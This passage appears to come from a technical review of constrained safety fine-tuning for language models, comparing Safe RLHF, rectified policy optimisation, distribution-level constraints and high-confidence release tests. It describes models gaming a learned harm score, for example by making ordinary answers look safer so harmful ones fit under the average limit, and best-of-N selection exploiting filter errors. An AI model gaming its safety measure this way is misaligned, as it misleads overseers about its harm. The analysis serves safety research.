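where the expectation averages over prompts and answers, and the cost limit $d$ is usually 0. Training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every answer. They replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible answers.

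"Safe RLHF" fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three successive rounds under a constraint on harm. From the second round on, researchers added adversarial prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the model. Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.5% after the third round, and helpfulness also improved. The test prompts included a tenth of the adversarial prompts from each round, so they partly resembled the training prompts. Each round also added new prompts and labels, so the constraint can't be credited with the whole improvement. In a more informative comparison within the first round, seven fixed penalties on harm, with weights from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than a Lagrange multiplier that adjusted during training.

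The result that the best policy has no slack carries over to language models. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that for a given multiplier $\lambda$ the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from it. If the optimal $\lambda$ is positive, the expected cost equals $d$ exactly. Unlike the delivery robot's multiplier, this one picks out a single policy, because the drift penalty rules out ties.

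Suppose the original model fully answers a dangerous request half the time and refuses otherwise. The full answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while the refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of $-1$, and $\beta=1$. Without a limit on the expected cost, the best policy gives the full answer 88% of the time. With a limit of 0, the optimal $\lambda$ is 1 and both responses score 1, so the model still gives the harmful answer half the time.

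### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

In the robot tasks, costs were never negative, so a limit on their average also limited how often large costs could occur. This no longer holds when costs can be negative. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the result "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of $-10$ and 5. The average of $-2.5$ is within a limit of 0, even though the second answer is harmful.

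The problem gets worse when dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose the average cost must not exceed zero. If 90% of prompts are ordinary and their answers have a cost of $-10$ each, the answers to the other 10% can have a cost of up to 90 each. If the model learns to make its ordinary answers look safer, lowering their cost to $-20$ each without making anyone safer, that limit rises to 180.

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimisation, sets negative costs to zero before averaging. It requires

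$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,C(x,y)\}\big]=0,$$

so the two answers in their example count as a violation of 2.5. When an answer is harmless, training only tries to make it more helpful. When it is harmful, training also tries to reduce its cost, with a weight that grows as long as any harmful answers remain. The weight never falls, but it has a cap, so in practice the method discourages harmful answers without ruling them out.

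Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use a similar-looking penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, $\lambda\max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[C]-d\}$. But they average before setting negative values to zero, so the same example incurs no penalty. They acknowledge that their constraint holds only on average, and argue that enforcing it on every answer would make training brittle.

Peng and colleagues tested for compensation directly by choosing prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, even though nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training with Safe RLHF did little to reduce the number of harmful answers, while the rectified method reduced it substantially. They repeated the training with five random seeds. In the last steps, about a third of the answers in each batch were still harmful under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under the rectified method.

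They then compared complete models trained from Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. SACPO, the other method in the table, trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages, without reinforcement learning. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset Dai and colleagues released. The cost model evaluated answers to test prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, evaluated answers to 100 prompts from that dataset and 418 from other sources.

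| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmful, by cost model | Harmful, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.2 | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.3 | 19.3% | 40.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.9 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | basic fine-tuning only | 7.5 | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
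| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.1 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.4 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

Both Safe RLHF models had average costs far below the limit of 0, yet 9% and 23% of their answers were harmful by the cost model's standard. Llama3.2-3B trained with SACPO exceeded the limit even on average, so its safe answers did not offset its harmful ones.

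It is less certain that rectification caused the whole improvement. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared their model with one that Dai and colleagues had already published. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both models but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for the rectified one. They also scaled its helpfulness term down to a twentieth, and they don't mention doing the same for Safe RLHF.

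Another remedy is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort the costs of the new model's answers and of the original model's answers, and compare them rank by rank. Their constraint requires the cost reductions, averaged over all ranks, to be at least 10, but as written it doesn't subtract the increases at ranks that get worse. If half of the ranks improve by 20 and the other half worsen by 30, the constraint holds even though the average cost rises by 5. With equal weights, it is therefore weaker than requiring the average cost to fall by 10. Chittepu and colleagues say that these increases typically shrink towards zero as training proceeds, and they offer versions of the constraint that give more weight to the most harmful answers.

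A 3-billion-parameter model was trained with seven different weightings of its answers. According to the cost model, Safe RLHF gave harmless answers to 93% of test prompts. Five of the weightings scored 94% to 97%, while equal weighting scored 92% and the remaining one 88%. The version with the highest score counted only the worst answers in training, and it was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

### Testing the average before release

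Safe RLHF offers no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts held back from training, which avoids selecting a model because its cost happened to look low. The algorithm releases the model only if

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le d,$$

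where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ test answers, and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. Otherwise it returns no model. During training, it enforces a stricter version of the limit to make passing more likely. If the mean cost is approximately normally distributed, the chance of releasing a model that exceeds the limit on average is at most $\delta$.

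With $\delta=0.1$ and a limit of 0, the algorithm released no unsafe model in 30 trials. This is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the claimed maximum of 10%. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained one model per method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while their method met all five. They did not try Safe RLHF with an ordinary safety margin, which might have worked as well.

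The guarantee covers the average cost on prompts like those in the test. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary, with answers that cost $-2$, and 5% are dangerous, with answers that cost 20. The average cost is $-0.9$. With 4,000 test answers, the upper bound on that average is about $-0.8$, so the model passes even though it answers every dangerous prompt harmfully. If the share of dangerous prompts doubles to 10%, the average rises to 0.2 and the model exceeds its limit. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and warn that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may reword them to avoid detection.

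*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that algorithms of this kind can certify a model they return but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained.

### Prompts unlike those in training

Evidence on how these models behave when the prompts change is limited. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the rectified method cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers by 93% on prompts from the training dataset, but by only 63% in the GPT-4o test, where most prompts came from elsewhere. The judge also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the prompts. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on the outside prompts because they thought it might be inaccurate there.

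The 2026 study of cost distributions tested its models on HarmBench, a public collection of adversarial requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one. Safe RLHF beat the original model on 68% of prompts and lost on 12%, so at least some of its safety carried over to these requests. One version that gave more weight to harmful answers beat Safe RLHF on 30% of prompts and lost on 21%, with little variation between the three seeds. For several other versions, the margin was smaller than the variation between seeds. These comparisons do not measure how many answers were harmful, since the less harmful of two answers can still be harmful.

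The largest reported difference comes from Pandit and colleagues, who tested their model and Safe RLHF on 120 adversarial prompts that neither model was trained on. Safe RLHF gave 98 harmful answers and their model gave 14. But they judged the answers with the cost model they had used to train their model, so the test favours it. When people compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts, some of them adversarial, they found Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF less harmful in 455, a much smaller advantage.

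None of these experiments measures whether a model that met its average cost limit in training still met it on the new prompts. The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. An adversary who adapts to a particular model would be a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. Pandit and colleagues concede that their model may not stay safe as attacks evolve.

### When the harm score is wrong

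Every constraint above applies to a learned score, so a model can satisfy the constraint and still be harmful. Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 96% of test answers correctly, but the next two were right only about 85% of the time, after adversarial prompts were added to the data. People also disagree about what is safe, and the crowdworkers' rate of agreement was only 67%.

Pandit and colleagues had experts check answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted 94 of the Safe RLHF model's answers as harmless, while Pandit and colleagues' own cost model accepted 786 of the same answers. The experts confirmed 86 of the 94 and 714 of the 786, so Safe RLHF's cost model must have rejected at least 628 harmless answers. Pandit and colleagues found that it often reacted to words such as "dangerous", even in a refusal. Its low acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with Peng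 and colleagues' test, in which it accepted 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers, although the prompts were different.

A language model becomes unsafe when the cost model accepts harmful answers, whereas false alarms mainly make it less helpful. The share of accepted answers that were harmful was about the same for the two cost models, at 8.5% for Safe RLHF's and 9.2% for Pandit and colleagues' own.

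They also blame the training method, arguing that comparisons between answers come to outnumber the harm labels. Five answers, for example, give ten comparisons but only five labels. However, Dai and colleagues' formula includes a label term for both answers in each comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. Over-reliance on keywords seems a more likely cause of the false alarms.

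The high-confidence method has a different weakness, because Chittepu and colleagues trained its cost model only on comparisons between answers. Adding 5 to every cost changes none of these comparisons, so the training doesn't determine the cost at which an answer becomes harmful. The method can certify that the average cost is below 0, but 0 doesn't necessarily separate harmless answers from harmful ones.

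Optimising for reward can make even rare errors in the harm score matter. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that sample $N$ answers, discard those that a learned filter rejects, and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of sampled answers are harmful, pass the filter and earn more reward than any harmless answer. The chance of returning a harmful answer is then

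$$1-0.99^N,$$

which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. A filter that misses so few harmful answers could look excellent in an ordinary accuracy test. The theorem covers selection among independent samples, not training, but training also favours answers that combine high reward with an acceptable harm score.

Wachi and colleagues show that limiting how strongly the system favours particular answers also limits this effect. Let $\kappa$ be the share of accepted answers that are harmful, and let $K$ measure how far the system departs from choosing among accepted answers in proportion to how often the original model produces them, with $K=1$ for no departure. The chance of a harmful answer is then at most

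$$\kappa+\sqrt{(K-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

For $\kappa=0.01$ and $K=2$, the chance is about 11%, however many answers the system samples. At $K=1$ it falls to 1%, but the system then does not use the reward scores. Reducing the chance further requires a better filter or an original model that produces fewer harmful answers.
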